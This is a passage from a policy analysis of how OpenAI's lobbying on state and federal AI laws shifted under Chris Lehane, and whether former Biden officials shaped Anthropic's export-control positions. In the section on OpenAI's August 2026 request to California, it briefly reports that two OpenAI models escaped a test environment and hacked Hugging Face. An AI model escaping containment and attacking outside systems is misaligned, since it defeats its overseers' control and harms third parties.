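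OpenAI could also be blunt in those years. In May 2023, while touring world capitals to call for regulation, Altman told reporters in London that the company might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. He soon took this back, according to Perrigo. During the fight over SB 1047 the following year, OpenAI reportedly paused plans to expand its San Francisco offices, which would have been similar pressure. The company declined to discuss the report with Lapowsky.

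A former employee said that by then the policy team was "like a bulldog", attacking bills that some of OpenAI's own staff supported. This firsthand account describes the period around Lehane's promotion, when he and Makanju were both senior figures, so it doesn't show which of them was responsible.

The clearest examples of harsher tactics came later. In December 2024, OpenAI announced plans to restructure as a for-profit company, and it then sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had opposed it. A sheriff's deputy delivered one to the home of Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a small AI safety group. The subpoena demanded his communications with Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, including any about SB 53, which Encode supported. Calvin thought the company was trying to intimidate people who backed the bill.

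OpenAI replied that its lawyers, not Lehane, decide what documents to demand, and Kwon called the subpoenas routine. The company also denied that Lehane had any part in its legal strategy against the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. Its lawyers had asked for details of Raine's memorial service. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said the requests looked like opposition research, or digging up damaging information, but admitted he had no evidence that Lehane was involved. These cases show that OpenAI fought hard while Lehane was there, but they are poor evidence that he made it do so.

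A dispute over a California ballot measure is better evidence, because OpenAI itself attributes its tactic to Lehane. Common Sense Media, a group that works on children and technology, proposed a measure on AI and child safety, and OpenAI responded with a less extensive one. Critics thought OpenAI wanted to defeat both measures by making the campaign confusing. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told Lapowsky that Lehane had led the decision to put forward the competing measure, and said the aim was to protect children quickly. The two sides later agreed on a joint version.

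Lehane's earlier career also makes it easier to believe that he influenced OpenAI's tactics. A 2012 book he co-wrote advised people in a crisis to "respond with overwhelming force". He had helped Airbnb fight local housing rules and had set up a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited money on elections, for the crypto industry. OpenAI had no history of campaigning in elections when he joined, but in 2025 its president helped fund Leading the Future, an AI super PAC that was created with Lehane's input and copied the crypto one.

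Some caution is reasonable because many of the sources were anonymous and Transformer's publisher has received money from the Future of Life Institute, which has also funded Encode, as the profile discloses. But people who like Lehane described him in much the same way as people who don't. Emilie Choi, the chief operating officer of the crypto company Coinbase, praised him as a "guerilla warrior". A friend and former colleague said Lehane would rather tell opponents that regulation was a bad idea than work out what they wanted to hear.

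The same friend said that Lehane has to believe in a fight before he takes it on. If so, he would have had to agree with OpenAI's position before defending it, which is another reason to doubt that he supplied it. Altman had seen how Lehane worked during the 2023 board crisis and knew what sort of person he was hiring. OpenAI may have decided that it needed to fight harder and then looked for someone to do it. Even then, it would have needed Lehane, or someone with similar experience, to know what a ballot campaign or a super PAC could achieve.

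## Why did OpenAI later support some state AI laws?

In August 2025, OpenAI asked California to let it satisfy the state's planned AI safety rules through agreements it was already making elsewhere. A year later, it asked California to make those rules stricter. Lehane ran the policy team throughout, so the change wasn't due to a new policy chief.

### California and New York in 2025

Six weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, Lehane wrote to Governor Newsom. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), he proposed that California treat a frontier developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or had a safety agreement with a US federal agency. He didn't name SB 53, which the legislature was then considering. OpenAI could have met either condition almost at once, because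 it had said the week before that it would sign the European code and had committed to working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's successor to the AI Safety Institute.

The European code imposes real duties, some of them close to what California was planning. But a developer could have chosen the voluntary federal agreement instead. Lehane had offered the White House much the same bargain in March, proposing that companies cooperate with federal testers and be exempt from state rules. After Congress refused to exempt them, he asked a governor to do it. He also repeated the argument that state laws would help China.

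*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53. Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed, said the company worked consistently to weaken SB 53 and SB 1047. Calvin is an opponent of OpenAI, but Lehane's letter supports the claim about SB 53, since Lehane's proposal would have let OpenAI avoid the state's own requirements.

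New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with its deployment ban intact. In December, Governor Hochul proposed replacing the text with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators then won back some measures that went beyond California's. The rewrite removed the deployment ban but also added duties. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that developers must now publish a report on each new model, and that large ones must tell a state regulator who owns them.

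Lehane still preferred a single federal standard, but he told the New York Times that New York and California together were "a big step in the right direction", as IAPP reported. By then Congress had refused for a second time to block state AI laws, leaving preemption out of the annual defense bill.

OpenAI's influence on the rewriting is disputed. In May 2026, Lehane told Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* that the company had been particularly successful in working through the two governors, who worried that their states would lose some of the AI economy if their laws were too strict. Calvin also thought OpenAI had pressured Hochul to copy California. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one company had engineered the governor's decisions, and Hochul's office didn't comment. Lehane, as a lobbyist, had reason to claim credit, and Calvin, as a critic of OpenAI,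 may have been too ready to blame it, but both believed the company had influence even though they were on opposite sides.

### Reverse federalism

In the same interview, Lehane used the term "reverse federalism" for OpenAI's plan to have large states copy one another's safety laws. Companies would then face one set of rules in practice, even without an act of Congress. He said this would create the standards "that we originally called for at the federal level".

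Lehane took the idea from data privacy. Technology lobbyists had persuaded many states to pass nearly identical privacy laws while Congress failed to pass one of its own. Privacy advocates thought many of those laws favored the industry, particularly because they stopped people from suing over violations. Lehane said OpenAI was asking for relatively strong AI rules, partly to win back public trust. He also thought California and New York would regulate AI whatever OpenAI did, so the company could only influence the kind of rules they chose.

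Lehane was promoting this strategy before he called it "harmonization". In his August 2025 letter, he urged California to harmonize its rules with federal and international ones and create "a national model for states to follow". He used the name in a February 2026 opinion piece for Fox News, *AI raises the stakes for national security*, in which he said that California and New York were helping to create a de facto national standard.

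OpenAI also still wanted federal preemption. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026), it asked Congress to build a federal law on the California, New York and Illinois measures, and then preempt state laws on the same frontier risks. States would still regulate other subjects, such as young people's safety and the environmental effects of data centers.

### Two bills in Illinois

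In April 2026, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected developers from liability if their models killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or did more than $1 billion in property damage. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) explains that a developer would have needed a public safety plan and lost the protection only if it caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, called this "pretty indefensible". *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reports that several policy experts told Wired the bill was more extreme than others OpenAI had supported.

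About a month later, OpenAI endorsed a very different Illinois bill, SB 315, which Anthropic also supported and Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as largely following those of California and New York, but it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Calvin had expected OpenAI to try to remove the audits and was pleasantly surprised when it didn't. He told Politico that the company's earlier work in the states had looked "extremely reactive and haphazard", whereas its approach in Illinois looked more like a deliberate reset.

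A company could want both Illinois bills, accepting audits in return for protection from lawsuits. But in its June proposal to Congress, OpenAI wrote that liability rules "should not provide blanket safe harbors from responsibility". OpenAI could argue that SB 3444 wasn't a blanket safe harbor, because reckless companies would still have been liable. Still, SB 3444 was an odd bill to support if OpenAI had been following a settled plan to make state laws match, because neither California nor New York had anything like it.

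### How the new laws differ from SB 1047

The table compares the main duties, based on the text of SB 1047 and on summaries of the later laws from the Future of Privacy Forum and the law firm Latham & Watkins.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down completely | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
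| Published safety plan | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Highest fine | 30% of computing cost | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

Under SB 1047, the highest fine for a model trained with $1 billion of computing would have been $300 million, a hundred times the maximum for a violation in New York or Illinois.

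The Illinois auditors check each company against its own published standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), so a company with modest standards could pass easily.

### A new position, another route or weaker laws?

OpenAI may have supported state laws once they were weak enough. This explanation fits New York, where Lehane praised the RAISE Act after Hochul had removed the deployment ban. It fits California less well, because SB 53 never had such a ban and OpenAI still looked for a way around it. It can't explain why OpenAI endorsed a stricter law in Illinois when it could have asked for a copy of California's.

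Or OpenAI may have wanted a single national standard all along and turned to the states when Congress wouldn't provide one. The dates fit this quite well. Lehane wrote to Newsom after the first defeat in Congress and praised New York's law after the second. Curi also describes reverse federalism as a way around Congress's inability to pass technology laws. In its summer 2026 newsletter *Keeping America out in front on AI*, OpenAI still warned about a patchwork of state requirements and wanted states to align their rules if Congress was too slow. Similarly, the drug companies in Suarez's research tended to change strategy after losing.

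In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (July 15, 2026), Lehane wrote that state laws should share a few parts: published safety frameworks and risk assessments, incident reports, and independent audits. He warned that adding much more would lead to "policy creep" and a patchwork of laws. He also said that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts, which would rule out much of what made SB 1047 different.

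Meanwhile, Leading the Future, a super PAC that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund, was trying to preempt state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*). Politico reported that its network spent well over $1 million opposing the congressional campaign of the RAISE Act's lead sponsor. Brockman's donations aren't company policy, but they make it harder to believe that all of OpenAI's leaders had come to like state regulation.

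The desire for a single standard doesn't explain everything OpenAI asked for in 2026. In June it wanted Congress to make CAISI test the most capable models before their public release, once the center had enough staff and expertise. In March 2025 it had proposed only a voluntary partnership. The new proposal was much weaker than the licensing system Altman had suggested in 2023, because CAISI could recommend safety measures but not block a model, and a company could release one if the testers missed their deadline. But OpenAI was asking for binding federal duties. If it had wanted only uniform rules, it could have asked Congress to copy SB 53.

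The tougher June proposal may have been a bargaining offer. Congress had twice refused to override state laws, so a company that still wanted preemption had good reason to offer stronger federal rules in exchange. OpenAI's ultimate goal may not have changed.

In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 so that companies would have to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and meet stronger cybersecurity requirements. This request is harder to explain if OpenAI mainly wants state laws to match, because an amended SB 53 would have differed from New York's law, at least until New York copied it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the request came a month after two of OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. One outside executive suggested that the extra costs would hurt smaller competitors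 more than OpenAI.

OpenAI went further on September 9, when Lehane called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four more California bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). One bill set up a way to approve organizations that assess AI risks, and another regulated AI auditors. The others covered children's use of companion chatbots and the screening of orders for synthetic genes. He wrote that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills but had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. He still wanted states to align their laws, but said this "does not mean freezing requirements in place".

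The endorsements are weaker evidence than they seem because all four bills had already passed the legislature. OpenAI could no longer do much about their wording, and it could gain goodwill by supporting them without giving up much. Still, companies rarely admit that they have changed their minds about a bill, and OpenAI did so without needing to. Around the same time, Forlini (2026) also saw a new approach in the company's negotiations over a chatbot law, in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*.

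So until spring 2026, OpenAI was mostly pursuing its old aim by different means, and it accepted mild state laws more readily than strict ones. From about May it also began supporting stronger duties than before, and by August bargaining with Congress no longer fully explained that support. Lehane led policy throughout, so the change didn't require a new policy chief, though he may have argued for it himself.

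The company's arguments also changed under Lehane, so he apparently didn't bring one fixed set with him. In August 2025 he cited competition with China as an argument against state rules. He didn't mention China in his July or September 2026 statement, although OpenAI's summer newsletter did. In the Fox News piece he compared AI with aviation, food and drug safety and financial markets, where the federal government sets safety rules. OpenAI had made similar comparisons in 2023, before he ran its policy team, when it wanted AI to be a licensed industry.

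### Ann O'Leary and the governors

If Lehane's presence doesn't explain the change, people who joined later still might. O'Leary and Ball are the two obvious candidates.

| Date | Hire | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | | Asked California to accept European or federal agreements as compliance |
| December 2025 | | Praised New York's rewritten RAISE Act |
| January 13, 2026 | O'Leary's appointment announced | |
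| February 2026 | | Called for state and federal "harmonization" |
| April 2026 | | Backed the liability shield in Illinois |
| May 2026 | | Endorsed the Illinois bill with yearly audits |
| June 2, 2026 | | Asked for mandatory federal testing, and for preemption |
| July 6, 2026 | Ball's start date | |
| July 15, 2026 | | Warned states against "policy creep" |
| August 2026 | | Asked California to strengthen SB 53 |
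| September 9, 2026 | | Endorsed four more California bills |

O'Leary had been Newsom's chief of staff and came to OpenAI from the law firm Jenner & Block. She should know how a governor's office handles a difficult bill, which would be useful to a company that thinks governors have the final say. But before OpenAI announced her appointment, Newsom had signed SB 53, Hochul had rewritten the RAISE Act, and Lehane had praised the combination of the two laws. So OpenAI is more likely to have hired O'Leary to help with a strategy that was already working than to have got the strategy from her.

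She could have had more to do with Illinois. OpenAI endorsed the audit bill four months after announcing her appointment, about when a new vice president's influence might show. But she was already there when the company backed the liability shield, before it endorsed the audit bill. If she persuaded the company to accept audits, she had earlier either failed to stop it from backing the shield or not objected. Public accounts of the Illinois decision quote Lehane and don't mention her.

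We also can't tell from her past job which side she would have taken. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, so someone who shared his views could have been comfortable with almost everything OpenAI did in the states.

### Dean Ball and preemption

Ball had been a senior AI adviser at the White House science office and a main author of the AI Action Plan. At OpenAI he leads the new Strategic Futures team, which studies frontier AI risks, effects on jobs, and the relationships among labs, governments and society. He reports to Jason Kwon, who signed the 2024 letter against SB 1047, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*.

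His hiring is a useful test because, according to The Verge, he had publicly questioned OpenAI's preemption proposal in March 2025. The company evidently didn't require its policy hires to have agreed with it on everything. If he changed its position, OpenAI should have become more cautious about preemption after he arrived.

The clearest change came before Ball started at OpenAI. In its June 2026 proposal, OpenAI made preemption conditional on a comprehensive federal framework with binding duties, rather than on voluntary cooperation as before. It repeated that condition in its policy agenda the next day. Ball's hiring became public about two weeks later, so he may already have been talking to the company.

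Since Ball joined, OpenAI has kept asking for national rules. Lehane didn't explicitly ask for preemption in his July or September statements, but he didn't withdraw the request either. The July statement came nine days after Ball started, which is very little time for a new employee to change a company's policy.

Ball had more time to influence OpenAI's August and September requests for stricter rules. But they would have been a surprising result of hiring a main author of the largely deregulatory Action Plan, and Lehane gave other reasons for them. In September he cited the abilities of OpenAI's new model Astra, early evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, and an essay in which chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called for "extreme caution". Ball's team covers frontier risks, among other subjects, so it may have contributed to the parts about when companies should slow or stop development.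 However, OpenAI had already asked the government in June to track AI's ability to improve itself and use the results to inform decisions about the pace of development.

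## Did former Biden officials shape Anthropic's position on export controls?

The former officials who joined Anthropic in 2025 had spent years building the chip controls that Anthropic wanted the government to keep, so they had no disagreement with their new employer on this issue. Dean Ball, by contrast, had questioned OpenAI's preemption proposal before he went to work there. Few people outside government know the chip rules well, so if former officials ever change what a lab asks for, we should be able to see it in Anthropic's position on export controls.

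### The "Biden ties" charge

From 2021 to 2025, Tarun Chhabra coordinated technology policy on Biden's National Security Council and led the development of US export controls, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. He then became Anthropic's head of national security policy. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, began advising the company. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that Buchanan was one of the main architects of the Diffusion Rule. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, also joined Anthropic.

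David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made the fullest version of the charge at the end of May 2025 in *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*, an episode of All-In, the podcast he co-hosts. He called Chhabra probably the most powerful Biden staffer on AI. He described "a very tightly wound network" of Anthropic, the Biden administration and effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on preventing AI disasters. One link was the marriage of Daniela Amodei, a founder of Anthropic, to Holden Karnofsky, who had directed grants at Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder.

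Sacks thought the network wanted "global compute governance", meaning that governments would decide who may have large amounts of computing power. He said Biden's policies, including the Diffusion Rule, looked much like that agenda. In his view, its supporters really feared any spread of AI, and had started calling themselves China hawks because a Trump administration would not listen to arguments based on that fear. He said a real China hawk would sell chips to the Gulf states to keep them out of China's orbit.

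In March 2026, Sacks still said that Anthropic wanted "a permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models", according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). He acknowledged that the company's motive might be ideology rather than a wish to keep out competitors.

We can check two parts of this claim against dated documents. If the officials gave Anthropic its position, that position should have first appeared or changed after they joined. And if the China argument was a pretext meant to persuade Trump, Anthropic shouldn't have been making national security arguments for controls while Biden was president.

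### What Anthropic wanted before it hired them

On July 25, 2023, Anthropic's chief executive made three policy recommendations to a Senate subcommittee. The first, in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), was to secure the AI supply chain, to maintain the US lead and keep the technology from "bad actors". This supply chain ran from the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips, to the chips, to the trained models on companies' servers. Chhabra was then running export-control policy at the White House, and the Biden administration had 18 months left.

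The testimony was much vaguer than Anthropic's later requests. Amodei didn't name China or any particular chip, or say which existing controls the government should change. But he presented the matter as one of national security and warned against handing the technology to "adversaries who do not share our values". So Anthropic did not invent that argument, at least, to appeal to Trump.

Sacks was right, though, that Amodei connected chip controls with domestic regulation. Amodei told the senators that good supply chain policies would give America "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies". A country with a safe lead can risk slowing its companies down a little, so people who dislike AI regulation have a reason to be suspicious of Anthropic's case for chip controls. But Amodei made the connection himself, in public, long before he employed anyone from the Biden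 White House.

By January 2025 Anthropic's position was far more definite. In the last weeks of the Biden administration, Amodei made his first big public push on chips, an op-ed calling for stronger export controls. He wrote it with Matt Pottinger, a Republican who had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. On January 29, nine days after Trump took office, Amodei published a longer argument for the controls, prompted by the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

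Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that models get steadily better as companies use more computing power to train them. The cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, by his guess about fourfold a year, but companies spend the savings on training even better models, so they keep wanting more chips. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. Whether China had such systems at the same time as the US would then depend on whether it could get that many chips.

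Amodei did not think DeepSeek's success was evidence that the export controls had failed. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips, worth roughly $1 billion, and he thought the controls were never meant to stop purchases on that scale. He argued that smugglers can hide that many chips but would struggle to hide $100 billion worth.

Several steps in this argument are disputable, especially the forecast. But the reasoning comes from research on scaling that Amodei had helped do at OpenAI years earlier, and he didn't need a former official to tell him any of it. He also called for a ban on H20 sales to China, which the Biden administration had left legal. If he was borrowing his views from Chhabra and Buchanan, it is hard to explain why he asked for more than their own administration had done.

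The table sets these statements beside what is known about the hires.

| Date | Anthropic's position | Former Biden officials |
|---|---|---|
| July 25, 2023 | Amodei asks Congress to secure chips, chip-making tools and models | Chhabra is running export-control policy at the White House |
| January 2025 | Amodei calls for stronger controls and a ban on the H20 | The administration leaves office on January 20 |
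| March 6, 2025 | Anthropic makes detailed requests on chips to the White House | Kelly joins at some point that month |
| April 30, 2025 | Anthropic defends the Diffusion Rule and asks for changes | Chhabra and Buchanan may or may not have started |
| May 30, 2025 | | Semafor reports that Chhabra is on staff and Buchanan is advising |
| September 10, 2025 | Jack Clark objects to H20 sales in answers to Congress | |
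| December 2, 2025 | Chhabra testifies to the Senate for Anthropic | |

The Daily Beast reported that Kelly started in March and, in June 2025, described Chhabra only as a recent hire. Chhabra's and Buchanan's exact start dates do not appear to be public. Kelly is the least relevant to export controls, because her job at Anthropic was to find socially useful applications for its models, and in government she had worked on testing AI rather than on chips.

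Other people at Anthropic might have supplied expertise earlier. Sarah Heck, whom the company promoted in mid-2025, had worked on the National Security Council under Obama, according to Fox News' *Anthropic's political footprint emerges after Trump blacklisting*. She would have understood how the government makes decisions about export controls. But she left that job years before the government first restricted AI chips in 2022, so she can't have brought the policy with her as Chhabra could.

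### Did the company change its mind about the Diffusion Rule?

The best evidence for the charge that former Biden officials shaped Anthropic's position concerns the Diffusion Rule, which Buchanan had helped design. In a February 2025 interview, Amodei called the rule a "less immediate concern to me because it's farther up in the supply chain", according to Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*. Less than three months later, Anthropic sent the Commerce Department a detailed defense of the rule.

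Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) argued that American chips were improving so fast that, by 2027, countries limited to older ones could pay ten times as much to train a model. It claimed the export-control rule would keep the largest data centers in the US, and it described smugglers who had hidden processors in a fake pregnancy bump and packed them with live lobsters. The company also warned against delay, because Chinese firms were stockpiling chips before the rule's effective date in May.

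Former officials could have caused Anthropic's shift from mild interest in the rule to a full defense of it. They knew the rule and presumably wanted it to survive, and at least one former White House official had joined the company in between.

But most of the content in Anthropic's April document was already in its March 6 submission, sent 45 days after the Biden administration ended. Both asked the government to let middle-tier countries with secure data centers get more chips through agreements between governments, lower the limit on purchases without a license, and increase funding for enforcement. Chhabra can't have introduced these requests as an employee if he joined after March 6, but he or Buchanan could have introduced them if they were helping by February.

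Anthropic also had an ordinary reason to write at length that spring. Commerce had issued the Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule, which an agency adopts while still asking for comments. Any company that cared about chips had to decide what it thought, and a new administration was deciding whether to keep the rule. Amodei's remark in February doesn't show that he opposed the rule, since he may just have been thinking about other things.

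A chip deal with the Gulf states suggests that Anthropic didn't simply adopt its adviser's opinions. In May 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates import hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Buchanan opposed the deal, according to Albergotti's source. Clark, then the company's head of policy, was more equivocal. He said at a conference that the US would want American chips in data centers around the world, but that very capable AI could turn those data centers into something like factories able to make "both cars and tanks", so their security would need a close look.

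So the former Biden officials can't be the source of Anthropic's general support for chip controls or its wish to ban the H20. They may have made Anthropic care more about the Diffusion Rule and contributed the detailed changes it asked for. Drafts of the March submission or the two men's start dates would resolve much of the uncertainty about their influence.

### A shared network

Sacks's argument could hold even if the officials changed no one's mind at Anthropic. People who had read the same papers, worked at the same institutes and taken money from the same donors might have reached the same view of chip exports before any of them changed jobs. The hires would then reflect agreement that already existed.

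The most detailed reporting on this is the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), which uses records obtained under freedom of information law and concerns the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held senior White House jobs from March 2021 to June 2022. While there, he brought in Buchanan, who ran CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, to help with AI policy.

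Matheny used a law that lets the government borrow experts from universities and similar bodies, which usually keep paying them. Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it every month. At the time, nearly all of CSET's funding came from Open Philanthropy, which gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021.

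Senator Ted Cruz had already argued in 2024 that AI companies were using this way of recruiting staff to influence the administration's policy from the inside.

Buchanan told the newspaper that he had obeyed the law and the ethics rules and had taken direction only from Biden and his senior aides. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The article also includes the caveat that a donor's ties to a think tank don't show that the donor dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often choose people who already agree with them. The newspaper asked Matheny for comment through the RAND Corporation, which he now runs, but printed no reply.

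The arrangement seems less suspicious given the reimbursements, which meant that taxpayers ultimately covered Buchanan's pay while he worked at the White House. The timing also counts against the idea that he was there to serve Anthropic. The company was founded in 2021, and an investor who placed someone in government that year to protect the company's lead in AI would have needed extraordinary foresight.

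The documents don't mention every link. Chhabra had been a senior fellow at CSET before he joined the White House, according to his Aspen biography. Amodei cited Matheny approvingly in his 2023 testimony, but on AI and biological weapons, not chips. In June 2025, Richard Fontaine, who heads another Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security, joined the independent trust that oversees Anthropic.

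This explanation fits the dates better than the hiring explanation, because it correctly predicts agreement before anyone changed jobs. But it is very hard to test. Almost everyone who works on AI and national security in Washington knows everyone else, so a researcher who looks for connections between any two of them will usually find some. Amodei's co-author on chips, Pottinger, had worked in Trump's White House, and controls on China started under Trump and had supporters in both parties.

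The direction of influence is also unclear. Cruz suspected that companies were shaping the officials. But the Biden administration restricted exports of Nvidia's best chips in October 2022, nine months before Amodei's testimony, in which he noted that several governments had already taken steps of this kind. Chhabra may therefore have influenced Anthropic before he worked there. He and his colleagues turned chip controls from an idea in think-tank papers into a working policy, which is easier for a company to support than one it has to invent.

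### What the hires may have changed

Anthropic's arguments became more detailed between January and September 2025. Amodei's January essay covered the H20 chip in half a sentence. In September, Clark (2025), in *Questions for the Record*, explained to a House committee why the chip mattered. Its advanced memory, which China could not otherwise buy, made it good at running models, and Chinese firms had ordered $16 billion worth in the first quarter of the year. Clark also cited a $390 million smuggling case in Singapore and supported a $303 million budget for the bureau that enforces the controls.

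Someone with Chhabra's background could have helped a great deal with that, but so could a capable researcher with a few weeks, since Clark was mostly drawing on press reports and published analysis. The company also had more to discuss by then, because the administration had decided to let Nvidia sell the H20.

Chhabra also gave Anthropic a more authoritative witness. In December 2025 he testified for the company before a Senate foreign relations subcommittee (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). He had negotiated technology controls with Japan, South Korea, India and others, so he could answer questions about allies from experience, which neither Clark nor Amodei could do.

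The hires probably hurt Anthropic at the White House more than they helped. Albergotti reported that officials complained about them by name at a meeting in May 2025. The same officials were angry that Anthropic was lobbying against the moratorium on state AI laws, and annoyed by Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Amodei had also called Trump a threat to the rule of law in 2018 and endorsed Kamala Harris in 2024, according to Fox News. The administration is unlikely to have been friendly to Anthropic even if the company had not hired Chhabra.

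Still, the hires made it easier for Sacks to dismiss whatever Anthropic said about chips. He could treat its case as a company's attempt to revive Biden's policy, without answering Amodei's argument about scale. Amodei replied that October that Anthropic hires people for their expertise, integrity and competence, whatever their politics. Its policy staff did include Republicans. Fox News named three, one of whom had served in the first Trump administration. Reports differed on the party ties of the legislative analyst Benjamin Merkel. Albergotti listed him among those who had worked for Republicans, while The Daily Beast described him as Biden's liaison to the Senate until January 2025.

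The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries about AI catastrophes and often criticizes Anthropic, thought the company was "almost certainly simply snapping up talent that was available". Replying to Sacks in *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode of the All-In Podcast* (2025), Mowshowitz argued that people can sincerely want to beat China and disagree about how, since some want to spread American chips as widely as possible and others want to keep them out of the wrong hands. He added that Amodei talked about beating China so much that it made many people in AI safety uneasy, which would be strange if the talk were only a cover for their agenda.

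### The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's own models

In June 2026 the government used export controls against Anthropic itself. The company released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday, and by Friday, June 12, it was offline. The Commerce Department had sent an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a license for certain exports. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) gives two apparent causes, a worry that users could get around the model's safeguards and a phone call from Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, an Anthropic backer.

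The order stopped foreign nationals from using Fable and a related model, Mythos, both very good at hacking, according to Semafor's *Anthropic comes to Washington to meet White House officials* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. Axios described the result as effectively a licensing regime that might later extend to other labs. Less than three months earlier, Sacks had criticized Anthropic for wanting to make companies get Washington's permission before releasing a model.

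Officials blamed the dispute on Anthropic's conduct, claiming in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the company had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity and had not taken the matter seriously. Others said Amodei had been hard to reach. Anthropic disputed this, saying he was on the phone with the administration within 75 minutes, according to Fortune's *Anthropic clash with U.S. government* (2026). Within about a week, Trump said that he no longer saw the company as a threat and that Amodei had responded "very quickly", Quartz (2026) reported. The former Biden officials don't feature in these accounts of the dispute, though a year of complaints about them probably hurt Anthropic's relations with the administration.

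The episode tested whether Anthropic would still support export controls once they had hurt its own business. In September 2025 it had stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies, giving up hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, and Amodei said he wanted the same restriction "at the chip layer", according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI* (2025). That restriction was voluntary and affected only Chinese companies and their subsidiaries, while the June order also cut off users in allied countries. A speaker on Schneider's podcast complained that Canadians could not use the models while the chips used to make them could still reach China through loopholes.

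Anthropic could object to the order without contradicting itself. It had asked the government to restrict exports of certain models' weights, not to ban foreigners from using a model that stays on American servers.

There is little sign that Anthropic retreated afterwards. In August 2026 Amodei published a long post on X defending the company's approach to regulation and how it talks about AI's risks, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). He was responding to the investor Gavin Baker, who had claimed on Sacks's podcast, citing people he trusted, that Amodei thought Anthropic could become the world's only private company. The post was about regulation in general, so it is weaker evidence of Anthropic's position on chips. Anthropic last made a clear public request for chip controls in the spring, before the government applied export controls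 to the company's own products.

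## Did staff changes move Anthropic's positions on state AI bills?

In July 2024, six months before the Biden administration ended and its officials became available to hire, Anthropic listed in writing what it wanted from a state AI law. We can compare that list with the bills it supported later, which makes its record on state bills easier to test than its record on chips.

### The two letters on SB 1047

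On July 23, 2024, Anthropic sent the list in a "support if amended" letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the committee considering SB 1047 (Anthropic, 2024). That meant the company opposed the bill as it stood but offered to back a changed version. Hank Dempsey signed the letter as Anthropic's state and local policy lead.

At that point the bill would have let California sue a developer whose safety protocol fell short of the required standard, even if no harm had occurred. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have helped define the standard. Anthropic objected that nobody yet knew what a good standard was. Its leaders had spent months writing its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties a model's safeguards to its dangerous abilities, but found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

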